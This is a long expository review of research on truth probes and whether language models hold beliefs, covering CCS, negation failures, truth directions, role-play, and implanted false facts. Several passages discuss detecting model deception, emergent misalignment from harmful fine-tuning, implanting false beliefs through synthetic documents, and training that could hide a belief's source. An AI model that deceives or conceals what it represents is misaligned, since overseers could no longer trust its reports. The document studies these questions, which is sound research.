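Azaria and Mitchell (2023) trained a probe on 6,084 short statements that people had labelled true or false, such as "Scandium has the atomic number of 21" and "The hyena has a freshwater habitat". About half of the statements were true. The probe was a small neural network with three hidden layers. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) describe it in detail in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*.

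This method needs statements that people already know to be true or false, but a truth probe would be most useful when people don't know the answer. In 2022 Collin Burns and three colleagues proposed contrast-consistent search (CCS), which trains a probe without labels. It uses pairs of statements such as "The earth is flat" and "The earth is not flat". Exactly one statement in each pair is true, so if a model represents whether statements are true, some feature of its hidden states should take opposite values for the two.

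The probe computes a number p⁺ between 0 and 1 from the hidden state of the affirmative statement, and p⁻ from that of its negation. Training minimises the average over all pairs of

(1 − p⁺ − p⁻)² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The consistency term is zero when the probe's probabilities for a statement and its negation add up to one, as they should. The confidence term is zero when the smaller of the two probabilities is zero. Without the confidence term, the probe could get a perfect score by giving every statement a probability of 0.5.

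| p⁺ | p⁻ | Consistency term | Confidence term | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.64 | 0.81 | 1.45 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |

The formula does not depend on which statement is true. Swapping the two numbers in the last row would give the same sum, so someone still has to decide which end of the scale means "true". The table also shows why Levinstein and Herrmann warn against reading the outputs as credences. Even if a model had a credence of 0.6 in a statement, training would push the probe's output towards 0 or 1.

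Burns and colleagues reported that their probes were often more than 80% accurate, and slightly more accurate than the models' own answers. This suggested that a model might represent a statement as true while calling it false. But accuracy varied a lot between models. The best model reached 84.8%, while GPT-J, the only one in the study with the left-to-right design that most chatbots now use, reached 62.1%.

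### What negated sentences revealed

Levinstein and Herrmann rebuilt the supervised probe for LLaMA 30b (33 billion parameters). They then tested it on negations such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", which were largely missing from Azaria and Mitchell's data. The table gives the range of accuracies over three late layers. About half the statements in each test were true, so guessing would score about 50%.

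| Test statements | Training statements | Scientific facts | Companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Other topics | 81–83% | 72–77% |
| Negated | Other topics | 37–41% | 43–56% |
| Negated | All topics, plus negations from the other column | 53–60% | 57–63% |

A probe that ignored the word "not" would misclassify a negated statement whenever it classified the original correctly, so it would score about 18%. The probes scored 37–41%, between that and guessing. In the last row, the training data included the original of every test statement and hundreds of other negations, yet the probes did only slightly better than chance. Levinstein and Herrmann conclude that the probes were probably detecting a feature that correlates with truth in simple affirmative sentences rather than truth itself.

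CCS failed in a different way. On pairs made from the same facts and companies, its accuracy was 50–57%, although its loss was close to zero. In two of the three layers, the probe's output averaged at least 0.97 for affirmative statements and below 0.04 for negated ones. It had learned to detect the word "not", which satisfies both terms of the formula. Since about half the affirmative statements were true, it was right about half the time.

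Burns and colleagues had foreseen this shortcut and tried to block it by rescaling the hidden states of affirmative and negated statements separately, so that both groups had the same mean and spread. Levinstein and Herrmann did the same, but it didn't help with their sentences, which were short factual statements. Burns and colleagues had used longer and more structured pairs, such as film reviews introduced as positive or as negative. Levinstein and Herrmann's result therefore doesn't overturn the original accuracies, but it shows that a probe unrelated to truth can meet the CCS criterion.

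### Properties that coincide with truth

Levinstein and Herrmann accept that more negations in the training data would probably produce better probes. But they think a deeper problem would remain, because researchers can train and test a supervised probe only on statements they can label with confidence. This excludes statements such as "France is hexagonal" and "We are morally responsible for our choices". Nearly all the true statements that remain are also widely believed, easy to verify online and acceptable to the scientific community. A probe that detected any of these properties would score as well as one that detected truth.

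A probe for what most people believe might even score better than a probe for truth. Azaria and Mitchell's data included the sentence "Humans have five senses: sight, smell, hearing, taste, and touch", which is a popular simplification. The first probe's output would match a label of "true" for that sentence, but the second's might not.

Researchers can separate some of these properties by adding examples that have one without the other, just as unripe red apples separate redness from ripeness. Popular myths, for instance, are widely believed but false. But anyone who labels a myth as false relies on some authority, so the sentences labeled false will still be the ones that experts reject. Levinstein and Herrmann doubt that researchers can remove every such overlap and still label the sentences correctly.

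CCS needs no labels and so could use disputed statements, but logic doesn't single out truth either. Suppose a probe detects whether most people believe a statement. For a popular myth it gives 1 to the myth and 0 to its negation, so its loss is zero, although the myth is false. More generally, for any statement x and any property P,

Pr(x and P) + Pr(not x, or not P) = 1

whatever P is, because one of the two descriptions must apply. The probabilities of "x is true and commonly believed" and of its opposite therefore add up to one just as neatly as those of x and not-x.

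Even an accurate probe may not measure what the model believes. Levinstein and Herrmann imagine a forecaster who relies entirely on an uncle's stock tips. The uncle is always wrong, so the forecaster predicts the opposite of each tip and does very well. All the information in the forecasts comes from the uncle, but they contradict his beliefs, which he still follows when he invests. Similarly, a probe produces the most accurate output it can from the information it finds in the model, regardless of how the model uses that information.

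### Four criteria for a belief-like representation

Levinstein and Herrmann leave open whether language models have beliefs, but they reject a common argument that models cannot have any because all they do is predict the next token. What a system was trained to do is not enough to show how it works. Natural selection favoured organisms that reproduced, yet humans keep track of many truths because doing so helps them survive. Keeping track of truth might likewise help a model predict text, but only experiments can show whether models keep track of it.

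To guide such experiments, *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) proposes judging how belief-like an internal representation is by its accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use.

Accuracy requires that what researchers decode be mostly true on questions where the model ought to know the answer. Beliefs need to be largely correct to help explain why a model performs well. The philosopher Donald Davidson similarly argued that someone who wants to understand a speaker of an unknown language has to start by assuming that the speaker is right about obvious things, such as whether it is raining. Herrmann and Levinstein considered requiring only that beliefs be reasonable given the training data. This would be fairer to a model trained on falsehoods, but reasonableness is much harder to test. Accuracy alone is not enough, because many other properties coincide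 with truth on the available data.

Coherence requires the decoded beliefs to fit together. If the probe gives "Paris is in France" a high score, it should give "Paris is not in France" a low one, and it should score "the cup is to the right of the dog" and "the dog is to the left of the cup" alike. It should also work on combinations such as "Paris is in France and Proust was a French author". If rewording a sentence without changing its meaning changes the score, researchers are measuring the wording and can't tell what the model believes. But as CCS shows, coherent scores may have nothing to do with truth.

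Uniformity requires the same decoding method to work across subjects. Herrmann and Levinstein defend this mainly on practical grounds. An employer who uses a model to interview job applicants may want to know what the model believes about them, but nobody has labelled data on that. A probe trained on cities and chemical elements helps only if the model stores its beliefs about applicants in the same way. They admit that many accounts of belief do not require uniformity, and that a model could track truth differently in different subjects. A direction can also meet the requirement without representing truth, since it could represent the tense of a sentence equally well in every subject.

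Finally, the model has to use the representation as a belief. In Herrmann and Levinstein's example, a model has to recommend an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple for a walk in the rain. If researchers push its representation of "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards "false" and the model then recommends the newspaper, this is evidence that the representation guides its advice. Use is the hardest criterion to test in general, because the effect of a belief depends on the model's other states and goals. For example, an honest adviser and a liar both benefit from true beliefs but act on them differently. A change in behaviour is also weak evidence by itself, as the steering experiments showed.

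Harding's three conditions for representation are information, use and the possibility of misrepresentation. Herrmann and Levinstein's accuracy and use conditions correspond to the first two. They consider the third redundant, because a model that represents truth could always assign a statement the wrong truth value. Their other two conditions, coherence and uniformity, are specific to belief.

### Truth directions and the word "not"

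Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark found in 2023 that a straight line through the space of hidden states could separate true from false statements. They used simple, unambiguous sentences such as "The city of Paris is in France". They also altered the hidden states along this direction, as Herrmann and Levinstein describe, to see whether the model would change its answer when asked if a statement was true. The direction also worked for several other topics and sentence forms, but the direction for negated sentences about cities seemed to differ from the one for affirmative sentences. In a comment on the LessWrong post *How well do truth probes generalise*, one of the two researchers reported that truth probes seemed to generalise better in larger versions of LLaMA-2.

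In 2024 Lennart Bürger and two colleagues explained the trouble with negation by proposing two directions, not one. Let t be 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and let s be 1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. Roughly, hidden states vary with t along one direction and with s × t along the other.

| Statement | t | s | s × t |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | 1 | 1 | 1 |
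| Paris is in Australia | −1 | 1 | −1 |
| Paris is not in Australia | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| Paris is not in France | −1 | −1 | 1 |

In affirmative statements, t and s × t are the same, so training a probe only on those can't distinguish between them. A probe that learns s × t misclassifies every negated statement. As the last column shows, it detects whether the city belongs with the country, whatever the sentence says about the two. A model might compute this simply because "Paris" and "France" often occur together.

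Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, compared truth probes across the 32 layers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Probes trained on affirmative sentences about cities were almost perfect on other such sentences from layer 4 onwards. In layers 4 to 10, however, their AUROC on negated sentences was about 0, meaning they ranked nearly every false sentence above every true one. In the middle layers, the same kind of probe worked on both affirmative and negated sentences.

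The two directions account for this. At layer 7, the direction for s × t explained about 38% of the variance related to truth, and the direction for t explained about 10%. At layer 12, each explained about 33%, and in later layers the direction for t explained more than the direction for s × t. Bürger and colleagues had studied layer 12, so Poulis and colleagues think the two directions reflect a temporary stage of the computation.

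High accuracy on affirmative sentences is weak evidence that a probe measures belief. The layer 7 probe is nearly perfect on such sentences, but it would imply that the model believes both that Paris is in France and that Paris is not in France. The middle layers are better candidates because their hidden states reflect the meaning of the whole sentence.

### Whether one direction works for every task

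Researchers reached opposite conclusions in 2025 about how widely truth directions apply. In *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained four kinds of probe on affirmative statements and tested them on negated statements about the same topics. The probes succeeded on none of the six topics for Llama-2-7B, four for Llama-3.1-8B, and all six for Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. The kind of probe hardly mattered in the larger models. Bao and colleagues therefore attribute the failures that Levinstein and Herrmann found to the model rather than the probes. They also showed that the model's training matters, since the probes had AUROCs of 0.50–0.58 on a version of Llama-3.1-8B with random weights, compared with 1.0 on the trained model.

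However, they counted any AUROC above 0.5 as a success, which is a weak standard for a probe meant to detect belief. They also probed only one layer in each model. For Llama-3.1-8B this was layer 12, where Poulis and colleagues found the two directions about equally strong in the chat version. Some of the apparent gap between small and large models may therefore be due to how far the computation had progressed by the chosen layer.

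Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, reached a much more negative conclusion. They had models answer questions from seven datasets and trained a probe on each dataset to predict whether the answer was correct. Probes trained on three general-knowledge datasets worked on one another's questions, but probes trained on biology or mathematics mostly worked only on their own subject. Probes trained on six datasets did not do well on the seventh. Most pairs of probes also had very different weights, with a cosine similarity below 0.5 (1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle).

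The probes' failure to transfer between datasets is better evidence than the angles between their directions. As Haufe and colleagues showed for brain recordings, a decoder's weights depend on noise as well as signal, so two probes can point in different directions even if correct and incorrect answers differ in the same way in both datasets.

Another difference is that Azizian and colleagues' probes, unlike Bao and colleagues', had to separate the model's own right answers from its wrong ones. When a model believes its wrong answer, a belief probe should give that answer a high score, so even a perfect belief probe would do badly at this task. The probes' failure to transfer is a serious problem for anyone who wants to detect errors, but it is weak evidence about whether models have a uniform representation of what they take to be true.

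Poulis and colleagues also used given statements, but varied the task. Probes trained on single sums such as "37 + 15 = 52" had an average AUROC of 0.96 on statements about cities, despite the difference in subject. Probes generalized less well to harder statements. A probe trained on statements about how many of two cities are in a country had an AUROC of only 0.57 when there were five cities to count, while a probe trained on the five-city statements reached 0.82. The hidden states therefore contained information about the truth of the harder statements, but in a different form from the one the probe had learned from the easier statements.

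Adding "Is the following correct?" before simple factual statements also changed their truth directions, which were almost at right angles to those found without the question. Some probes transferred better with the question, and those trained on single sums reached an average AUROC of 1.0 on the city statements. Poulis and colleagues tested four models with 2 to 9 billion parameters. Their harder statements were also longer, so length may explain part of the effect of difficulty.

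A person's belief that Paris is in France doesn't normally depend on whether someone has just asked about it. The results are still compatible with a single belief that has different vehicles in different contexts. They mainly count against uniformity in Herrmann and Levinstein's practical sense, because a researcher who trains a probe under one prompt can't assume it will work under another.

### A favourable verdict on all four criteria

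Mendozza and Søgaard (2026), in *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*, tested all four criteria with linear probes on whole hidden states and on single attention heads. They report that large models do well on accuracy and moderately well on coherence. As evidence of use, they found that steering along the probes' directions reliably changes what the models do. As evidence of uniformity, they found that training on diverse data gave directions that were consistent across domains. The results were particularly good for attention heads. They conclude that language models can have propositional attitudes on some standard accounts of belief, such as minimal functionalism.

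This conclusion passes the substitution test better than most because it states which kind of account of belief it relies on. If believing something only requires an internal state that tracks truth reasonably well and affects behaviour, then evidence that a model has such a state is evidence of belief. The title leaves out that condition, so someone who thinks, as Fodor did, that beliefs have to be made of recombinable parts could accept all the results and reject the title.

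Two of the criteria also leave room for doubt. Steering can change behaviour through a direction that the model does not normally use, so the evidence for use would be stronger if particular changes in truth value had the expected effects, as in the umbrella example. Training a probe on many domains is a sensible way to find a common direction, but an employer or a safety researcher needs a probe that works in domains where nobody could have trained it.

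### Whether models know more than they say

CCS was slightly more accurate than the answers of the models it was applied to, and later papers often summarized such findings as "models know more than they say". In 2023 Kevin Liu and three colleagues compared probes with answers in two language models and distinguished three ways a probe can be more accurate, which they called confabulation, heterogeneity and deception. In confabulation, the model's answer is confident while the probe's output is uncertain. In heterogeneity, the probe is more accurate on some questions and the answers are more accurate on others. Deception is the only one in which the probe and the model confidently disagree, and they found few such cases. In most disagreements, one of the two was uncertain.

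Of the three, only confident disagreement looks much like saying one thing and believing another. In confabulation, the model's answer is more confident than the probe's output, which is a better description than "the model knows more than it says". The gap in confidence is a useful warning to users, but it involves no hidden knowledge of the right answer.

Comparisons like these also depend on how researchers determine the model's answer. In *Correctness Is a Direction*, Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026) computed the mean difference between the hidden states for correct and incorrect answers to fifty multiple-choice questions. On new questions, they picked the answer whose state lay furthest along this direction. In five models, this was more accurate than picking the answer whose wording the model gave the highest probability. The gain was up to 32 percentage points on two tests of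 knowledge and 38 to 52 points on TruthfulQA, a benchmark of common falsehoods. They concluded that models distinguish correct from incorrect answers internally but rarely use this distinction when answering.

But the probability of an answer's words is a poor measure of what a model would say, since it can also depend on the answer's length and how common its phrasing is. Some of the gap may therefore come from this measure rather than from knowledge the models failed to express.

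The gap was largest on TruthfulQA. Models may repeat popular falsehoods there even though their hidden states distinguish those falsehoods from the truth. Correct answers in this benchmark may also have a recognisable style, such as cautious wording, which a direction fitted to fifty of its questions could pick up.

*When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026) makes the comparison stricter by including the scores behind the answer. A model that answers "yes" to every question may still give "yes" a higher score when that is the correct answer, and this difference is part of its output. The paper argues that researchers who ignore the difference cannot establish that a model knows more than its output shows.

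A probe can still do better than these output scores. In one task, an ant moves on a grid and the model has to judge whether a proposed final position is correct. On short paths, a probe scored 0.70 while the output scores reached only 0.59 (chance is 0.5), so the hidden states contained information that the output lacked. On long paths, which the model could not follow, both were close to chance. But when models wrote their answers freely, ten simple features of the visible text predicted correctness at least as well as the probes did.

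A probe can also predict a model's mistakes without detecting anything about the model's view of its answer. In *Knowing Without Naming* (2026), a probe on a model's hidden states predicted with an AUROC of 0.58–0.72 which questions the model would get wrong. The average failure rate of five other models on the same questions was a better predictor, with an AUROC of 0.86–0.93. The probe was therefore mostly detecting how hard a question is for language models in general. The probability that the model gave to its own answer being correct also predicted mistakes better than the probe, with an AUROC of 0.72–0.84.

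*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) reports a similar result. Using hidden states improved predictions of correctness by at most about 3 percentage points over the best simple baseline, no more than the random variation between test sets. The paper has a good explanation for this. The model's own computation determines whether it refuses a question or makes up an answer, so its hidden states must reflect which it will do. But they need not represent whether an answer is correct, since that also depends on the world.

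### Putting a definition in place of "believes"

Bao and colleagues write that an ideal truthfulness probe can detect whether a model believes that a text is truthful. As with Azaria and Mitchell's probe, this is trivial if "believes" refers only to the probe's output. Their tests on negation don't establish the claim in the philosophical sense of "believes", because they did not change any hidden states and so could not show that those states affect what the model says or does. The tests do show that some large models' hidden states separate true from false statements on simple topics, with or without a "not". The probes could not do the same on models with random weights, so this is a finding about the trained models, and it makes the hypothesis of belief more plausible than Azaria and Mitchell's original result did.

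Researchers can also test a version of the claim that a model "knows more than it says", in which a probe predicts the right answer better than anything they can read from the model's output. This version holds for the ant on short paths, but there is little sign of it on long ones. Even the result for short paths does not show that the model believed one answer and gave another. That would require the information the probe detects to play the role of a belief elsewhere in the model's behaviour, for example by guiding its advice on a related question.

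Truth probes are trained to match factually correct labels, which is an obstacle to using them to measure belief, because beliefs can be false. Suppose a model has learned the myth that bulls hate the colour red and relies on it consistently, both when it advises walkers not to wear red coats near bulls and when it explains a bullfighter's cape. A belief probe should give the myth a high score, while a truth probe should give it a low one. Researchers normally choose statements that the model is likely to know the answer to, and the two probes would be indistinguishable on these.

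Testing truth probes on a model's consistent mistakes would be more informative. If a probe scores a mistaken claim as true, and changing the internal state it reads changes the model's advice about coats, the probe has probably found something that works like a belief. If it scores the claim as false, the probe may be good for checking facts, but it would wrongly flag a sincere mistake as a lie.

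## Belief under role-play, self-correction and further training

An actor who plays a flat-earther still believes that the Earth is round, and will say so after the show. Language models also say one thing in character and another out of it. A model playing Darwin may say that the aether carries light, and further training can make a model say that cakes bake at 450°F. Researchers have tested whether models believe such claims by checking the models' hidden states, replies to objections and reasoning about related questions.

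### Truth given the text

Researchers often test truth probes on single statements, but in ordinary use a model reads a statement after other text. In *Truth-value judgment in language models*, Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024) tested how earlier text affects truth directions, which they call "belief directions". The models read a premise and then a hypothesis. In one example, the premise was that four children are playing in some water, and the hypothesis was that the children are wet. In others, the hypothesis was an answer to a school science question.

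Schouten and colleagues trained one probe on hypotheses without premises. On the science questions, its average score for hypotheses that followed from their premises was 0.78 when the text called the premises correct and 0.59 when the text called them incorrect. They found no layer where a probe beat chance and was unaffected by the premises.

This is partly what we should expect of belief. Someone who cannot see the picture should become more confident that the children are wet after reading that they are playing in water. But when Schouten and colleagues replaced a premise with random characters or an unrelated sentence, the probes' scores often changed about as much as they had with the real premise. Training the probes on texts with premises reduced the effect of irrelevant text but did not remove it.

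Shifting the hidden states of the premises towards "false" along the same direction also lowered the scores of hypotheses that followed from those premises, by up to about ten percentage points, so the direction seems to help the model carry information from one sentence to the next. This evidence supports attributing to the model an occurrent estimate of how likely a statement is given the text so far, but not a standing belief. In one model family, chat training made the probes more likely to classify a premise as true just because it was asserted in the text.

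A conversation can reverse a probe's scores, as Lampinen, Li and colleagues found in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026). They trained a probe on Gemma 3 27B's answers to questions such as "Can sound travel through the vacuum of space?" When they told the model that it was opposite day and showed it a few reversed answers, the probe scored false answers above true ones. The probe may have learned which answer the model was supposed to give. So they trained a new probe that had to work on opposite day too.

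The new probe's scores also flipped when Lampinen and colleagues replayed a conversation in which a chatbot talks about its own consciousness, and another in which it ends up describing itself as a god. They flipped only for questions about the topic of the conversation, and stayed roughly the same for general science questions. Gemma had not written either conversation. A science-fiction story had a much weaker effect when the text presented it as a story.

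When a probe's readings reverse, that does not show that the model has lost track of the truth. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) describes a task in which a model's answer matches the truth in one role and contradicts it in another. A probe trained only on the first role cannot distinguish the truth from the answer, so its readings reverse in the second. A probe trained on both roles still read the truth in most cases tested. But the prompt had stated the truth, so this probe may only have read a stored copy of the prompt.

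### Historical characters

Sturgeon, Africa and Black compared several kinds of role-play in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* They had Llama 3.3 70B play ten historical figures, including Darwin and Marie Curie, and five period types, such as a Victorian spiritualist. For each character, they collected 120 false statements that the character would have believed, such as "The luminiferous aether transmits light waves" for Darwin.

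Four methods produced the characters. The two lightest were a prompt describing the character and a series of up to 32 questions and answers about the character's life. Persona fine-tuning trained the model on 300 answers in character. Character training, the most extensive method, used a short constitution written for each character. It first trained the model to prefer answers that followed the constitution, then trained the model on descriptions of itself as that character.

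The fifth intervention used harmful medical advice rather than a historical character. Training a model on narrowly bad examples like these can make it behave badly on many other subjects, an effect researchers call emergent misalignment.

Sturgeon and colleagues measured belief with a truth probe and two tests of behaviour. They scaled the probe so that false statements averaged 0 and true ones averaged 1. In the challenge test, they wrote a false claim into the model's side of the conversation and replied, "Are you sure? Many experts disagree." In the reasoning test, they asked a follow-up question whose answer depended on the claim.

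| Training | Shift in probe score | Claims defended | Reasoning consistent with the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persona fine-tuning | 0.05 | 14.2% | 34.5% |
| Character training | 0.12 | 62.3% | 70.1% |
| Emergent misalignment | 0.28 | 56% | 82% |

Prompts and examples also changed what the model said but barely affected the probe's scores. When given a character prompt, the model answered every question about its identity in character.

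The measures rank the methods differently. Emergent misalignment produces more than twice as much belief as character training when measured by the probe, but slightly less when measured by the challenge test. Sturgeon and colleagues define a model's "beliefs" as the combination of the probe's results and the two behavioural rates. They call this an operational shorthand and do not claim that models literally hold beliefs. But the definition doesn't specify how to combine the measures when their results conflict.

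The figures for emergent misalignment also cover different statements. The 0.28 shift averages two categories, denial of historical atrocities and praise for the people responsible, while the 56% covers all 13 tested. Averaging the published shifts over all 13 gives about 0.11, slightly less than the 0.12 for character training. So the probe results support the claim that emergent misalignment goes deeper than character training for statements about atrocities, but not for false statements in general.

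For false statements in the simple facts category, such as "Paris is the capital city of Germany", the probe's score rose by only 0.01. Yet models with emergent misalignment defended false claims at high rates in every category. Sturgeon and colleagues conclude that the behavioural test measures general rigidity in these models. Many of the other "false" statements are moral views, such as that married partners should cheat whenever they like, and it is unclear what a probe trained on facts measures when it scores them.

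Rigidity does not explain the results for persona fine-tuning. The fine-tuned models defended 64.9% of the true claims their character would have accepted, 14.2% of the false claims it would have believed, and 0.5% of the false claims it would have rejected. On a dispositional account, this is good evidence that the models mostly don't believe the character's errors, since they don't defend them or rely on them much.

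The results for character training are harder to interpret. The model still had a prompt describing its character during the tests, and an actor in character will also defend the character's views against a heckler. The evidence therefore shows only that the model accepts the claims within a role. To show belief, researchers would have to find the model relying on the same claims when nothing in the prompt calls for the character.

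In their conclusion, Sturgeon and colleagues write that in one regime the model is "playing a character it knows it is playing". By their definition, this means that the model speaks in character, the probe's scores barely change, and the model gives up most of the character's false claims when someone objects. Their measurements do not show that the model knows it is playing a character.

### Implanted facts

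Other researchers try to replace what a model has learned about the world. *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) compares three ways of implanting a false fact in Llama 3.3 70B: stating it in a persuasive prompt, editing the model's weights directly with AlphaEdit, and fine-tuning the model on 40,000 synthetic documents, such as news articles and textbook passages, that treat the fact as true.

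They define the depth of a belief by three properties:

- Generality means that the model uses the fact in related tasks. A model that believes cakes bake at 450°F should use that temperature when it writes code for a smart oven, and allow for it when it estimates a bakery's maintenance costs.
- Robustness means that the model keeps to the fact under pressure, for example when another model argues against it for four turns.
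- The third property is that the model's hidden states for the fact resemble those for true statements.

Weight editing did badly throughout. Prompting and training on synthetic documents both led models to use most of the facts across contexts, but prompted models often stopped using them under pressure. Models trained on documents usually continued to use them, even when told that their training had included something false. Asking a trained model to reason for longer, up to about 1,200 tokens, made almost no difference.

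The exceptions were claims that contradict basic knowledge. A model trained on documents saying that gravity follows an inverse cube law used this law in physics problems, but called it false when asked to find errors in a text. A person who did this would not fully believe the law, so the documents produced only some of the dispositions that belief involves.

Standard truth probes scored most implanted facts as true, whether they came from prompts or documents, while Sturgeon and colleagues' character prompts had only a small effect. The large difference between the prompts may explain this. Slocum and colleagues chose the most effective of 20 prompts written to make one claim convincing, whereas a character prompt describes a person, and the model has to infer what that person thought.

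A stricter test used a smaller model with 20 false and 20 true implanted facts. Probes were trained specifically to tell the implanted falsehoods from the truths, then tested on a subject left out of their training. They detected most of the falsehoods. Among those implanted by training on documents, however, they missed all the ones about events after the model's original training data ended, and three of five about earlier events.

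A probe that flags a statement as false does not show that the model disbelieves it. Slocum and colleagues found that one such probe relied partly on features for hypothetical scenarios and for how normal a text seems, and that the synthetic documents contained unusually many words expressing surprise. The probe may therefore have detected a trace that these odd texts left in the model. The same caution applies to their remark that prompted models "know" the implanted statements are false. Better evidence for that remark is that the models give the statements up, though they may just be following the latest instruction.

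Training a model on documents that state a plausible fact produces something close to belief on a dispositional account, because the model then repeats the fact, reasons from it and defends it in settings unlike the training texts.

Training a separate model for every false fact is expensive. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, instead trained one model on documents about thousands of false facts, with each document preceded by its fact in a special tag. They then put a new false fact in the tag. They counted the model as believing the fact if it acted on it without mentioning the tag or the prompt as its source. On simple questions, the belief rate rose from 0.09 for the original model to 0.86 after training on 10,000 facts. Under repeated objections, the trained model gave up its facts more often than models trained on a single fact did.

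Sutradhar and Roger say a model "believes" a fact if it behaves as if it believes it. They then use reinforcement learning to reward the model for acting on the fact without naming its source, and warn that this might hide the source without changing how much the model believes the fact. If belief were only behaviour, there would be little to worry about once the model behaved the right way in every test, so the warning makes sense only if belief also involves something behind the behaviour.

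They looked for this with a method that translates hidden states in the middle layers into words, and counted words such as "false" and "wrong". These words were common when the original model processed a false fact, but in the trained models they were no more common for false facts than for true ones. This is evidence that the trained models do not flag the facts as false in that way, but the method would not reveal a doubt stored in some other form.

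### Taking back a wrong answer

Models sometimes contradict themselves even when they haven't been given a role or trained on false data. When asked for a politician born in New York City, a model may name Hillary Clinton, yet give a different birthplace when asked where Clinton was born. Yang and Jia (2025), in *When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?*, collected errors like this from three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and let the models continue writing after the answer. The models retracted at most about a quarter of the wrong answers without being prompted.

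Yang and Jia then applied a probe trained on other datasets to separate right from wrong answers. It was poor at identifying which of the new answers were right, but much better at predicting which ones the model would take back. They conclude that the probe detects a "momentary" belief, which can contradict what the model says when asked directly about the same fact.

Steering the models at the last token of the answer tested for a causal effect. The steering direction was the mean difference in activations between right and wrong answers from the other datasets. Steering towards "wrong" made the models retract more than 70% of all their answers, and steering towards "right" reduced retractions almost to zero.

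Steering had part of its effect by changing whether the model kept writing. Llama 3.1 8B normally stopped immediately after 74% of its answers to questions like the one about politicians. Steering towards "right" raised this to 99%, and steering towards "wrong" lowered it to 0.2%. Yang and Jia therefore added the word "is" after each answer so that the model had to continue. It then took back 57% of its wrong answers without steering and 97% with steering towards "wrong". But only half of the answers it took back were wrong.

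Someone persuaded that a right answer was wrong would retract it, so this result fits the interpretation that steering changes a belief. A direction that made the model inclined to correct itself could also produce the result. However, the answers used to find the direction included no retractions, so the result is more than a relabelling of that behaviour.

Yang and Jia also copied parts of the steered computation into an unsteered run. Copying attention weights from selected heads raised the share of wrong answers the model retracted from 57% to only 59%. Copying the value vectors raised it to 98%, so a heat map of the attention weights would not have shown most of the effect.

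This evidence supports the existence of an occurrent verdict on the answer just given. It also supports one of the connections that functionalists describe, between a belief and what the believer asserts. Yang and Jia did not test whether the verdict also guides other choices, such as advice based on the answer. The contradictory replies about birthplaces are a reason to doubt that the verdict is part of a stable belief.

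### When the belief is a concept

One theory-based list of indicators of consciousness includes agency guided by beliefs that the system updates by monitoring its own states. Steinmetz Yalon, Goldstein and colleagues (2026) tested Llama 3.3 70B and Gemma 3 27B for this indicator in *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models*, but they do not claim to test for consciousness itself.

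They define beliefs as representations of concepts that emerge in response to an input. If a prompt says that the capital of France is New York and then asks for the capital, the competing beliefs are the representations of Paris and New York. To measure them, the researchers take each hidden state, insert it in place of "x" in a separate run of the model on the prompt "Sure, I'll tell you about x", and check whether the model writes "Paris" or "New York". The dominance of a belief is the share of hidden states that produce its word. If 60% produce "Paris" and 15% produce "New York", the difference is 0.45 in favour of Paris.

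In Gemma, the median difference was 0.45 in favour of the correct answer when the prompt contained only the question. It fell to 0.34 when the prompt mentioned the wrong answer neutrally, and to −0.35 when the prompt asserted that it was correct. A claim attributed to an encyclopedia had more effect than one attributed to a Reddit post. The difference also predicted which answer the model gave after reasoning.

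To test for a causal effect, Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues added a hidden state that encoded the rejected answer while the model was reasoning. This shifted the model toward that answer in 66.7–85.4% of cases, compared with 50% expected by chance. They counted any relative increase in the answer's score as a shift, even if the model's final answer didn't change.

The concept of Paris is not a belief in the philosophical sense, because it is neither true nor false. A model could represent New York strongly because it believes a claim about the city, is about to reject the claim or has been instructed to repeat it. Averaging over the whole response should reduce the effect of brief mentions, but the average still measures a concept rather than a proposition. In terms of what was measured, the finding is that a model is more likely to answer "New York" when "New York" is easier to decode from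 its hidden states. This evidence supports conclusions only about a concept's prominence and its influence on an answer.

The evidence for self-monitoring is weaker. The models saw 30 questions with unexplained labels for low, middle or high dominance, and then had to label new questions. Their accuracy was between 0.34 and 0.54, against 0.33 for guessing. In Gemma, inserting a hidden state for the wrong answer changed the labels while the text stayed the same, which suggests that the labels depend partly on internal states. Llama showed the same effect on factual questions but not on questions about what a pronoun refers to.

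### One credence behind many answers

Dennett's account suggests testing whether attributing a belief to a model helps to predict its other responses, which can be done without examining hidden states. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, tried this with questions about whether a patient has kidney disease, whether a player in the party game Werewolf is secretly the werewolf, and which of two conditions in a social science experiment produced the higher average result.

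For each of 500 cases of each kind, they asked a model for 16 responses, including probabilities, yes-or-no decisions and bets. They then tried to explain all 16 with a single number z between 0 and 1, which they interpret as the model's credence. For a decision to act only above a stated probability τ, they used

logit P(act) = α + β (logit z − logit τ)

where logit x = ln(x / (1 − x)), and α and β are constants fitted to the model's responses. Suppose α is 0, β is 4 and z is 0.5. If the instruction is to act above a probability of one third, the formula predicts that the model will act 94% of the time. If the threshold is two thirds, it predicts 6%.

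Smolin and Wilder estimated z from some of the responses and used it to predict the others. For the most capable models, the predictions ranked pairs of responses correctly about 80–95% of the time. They were much worse for weaker models. Using two numbers per case instead of one did not detectably improve the predictions.

This is good evidence of credences in an interpretationist sense, and it avoids the mistake of treating a single stated probability as the belief. It does not show that any hidden state stores z, since a model could compute each response afresh from the same facts. It also covers only questions with two possible answers and instructions that make clear how a probability should affect the decision.

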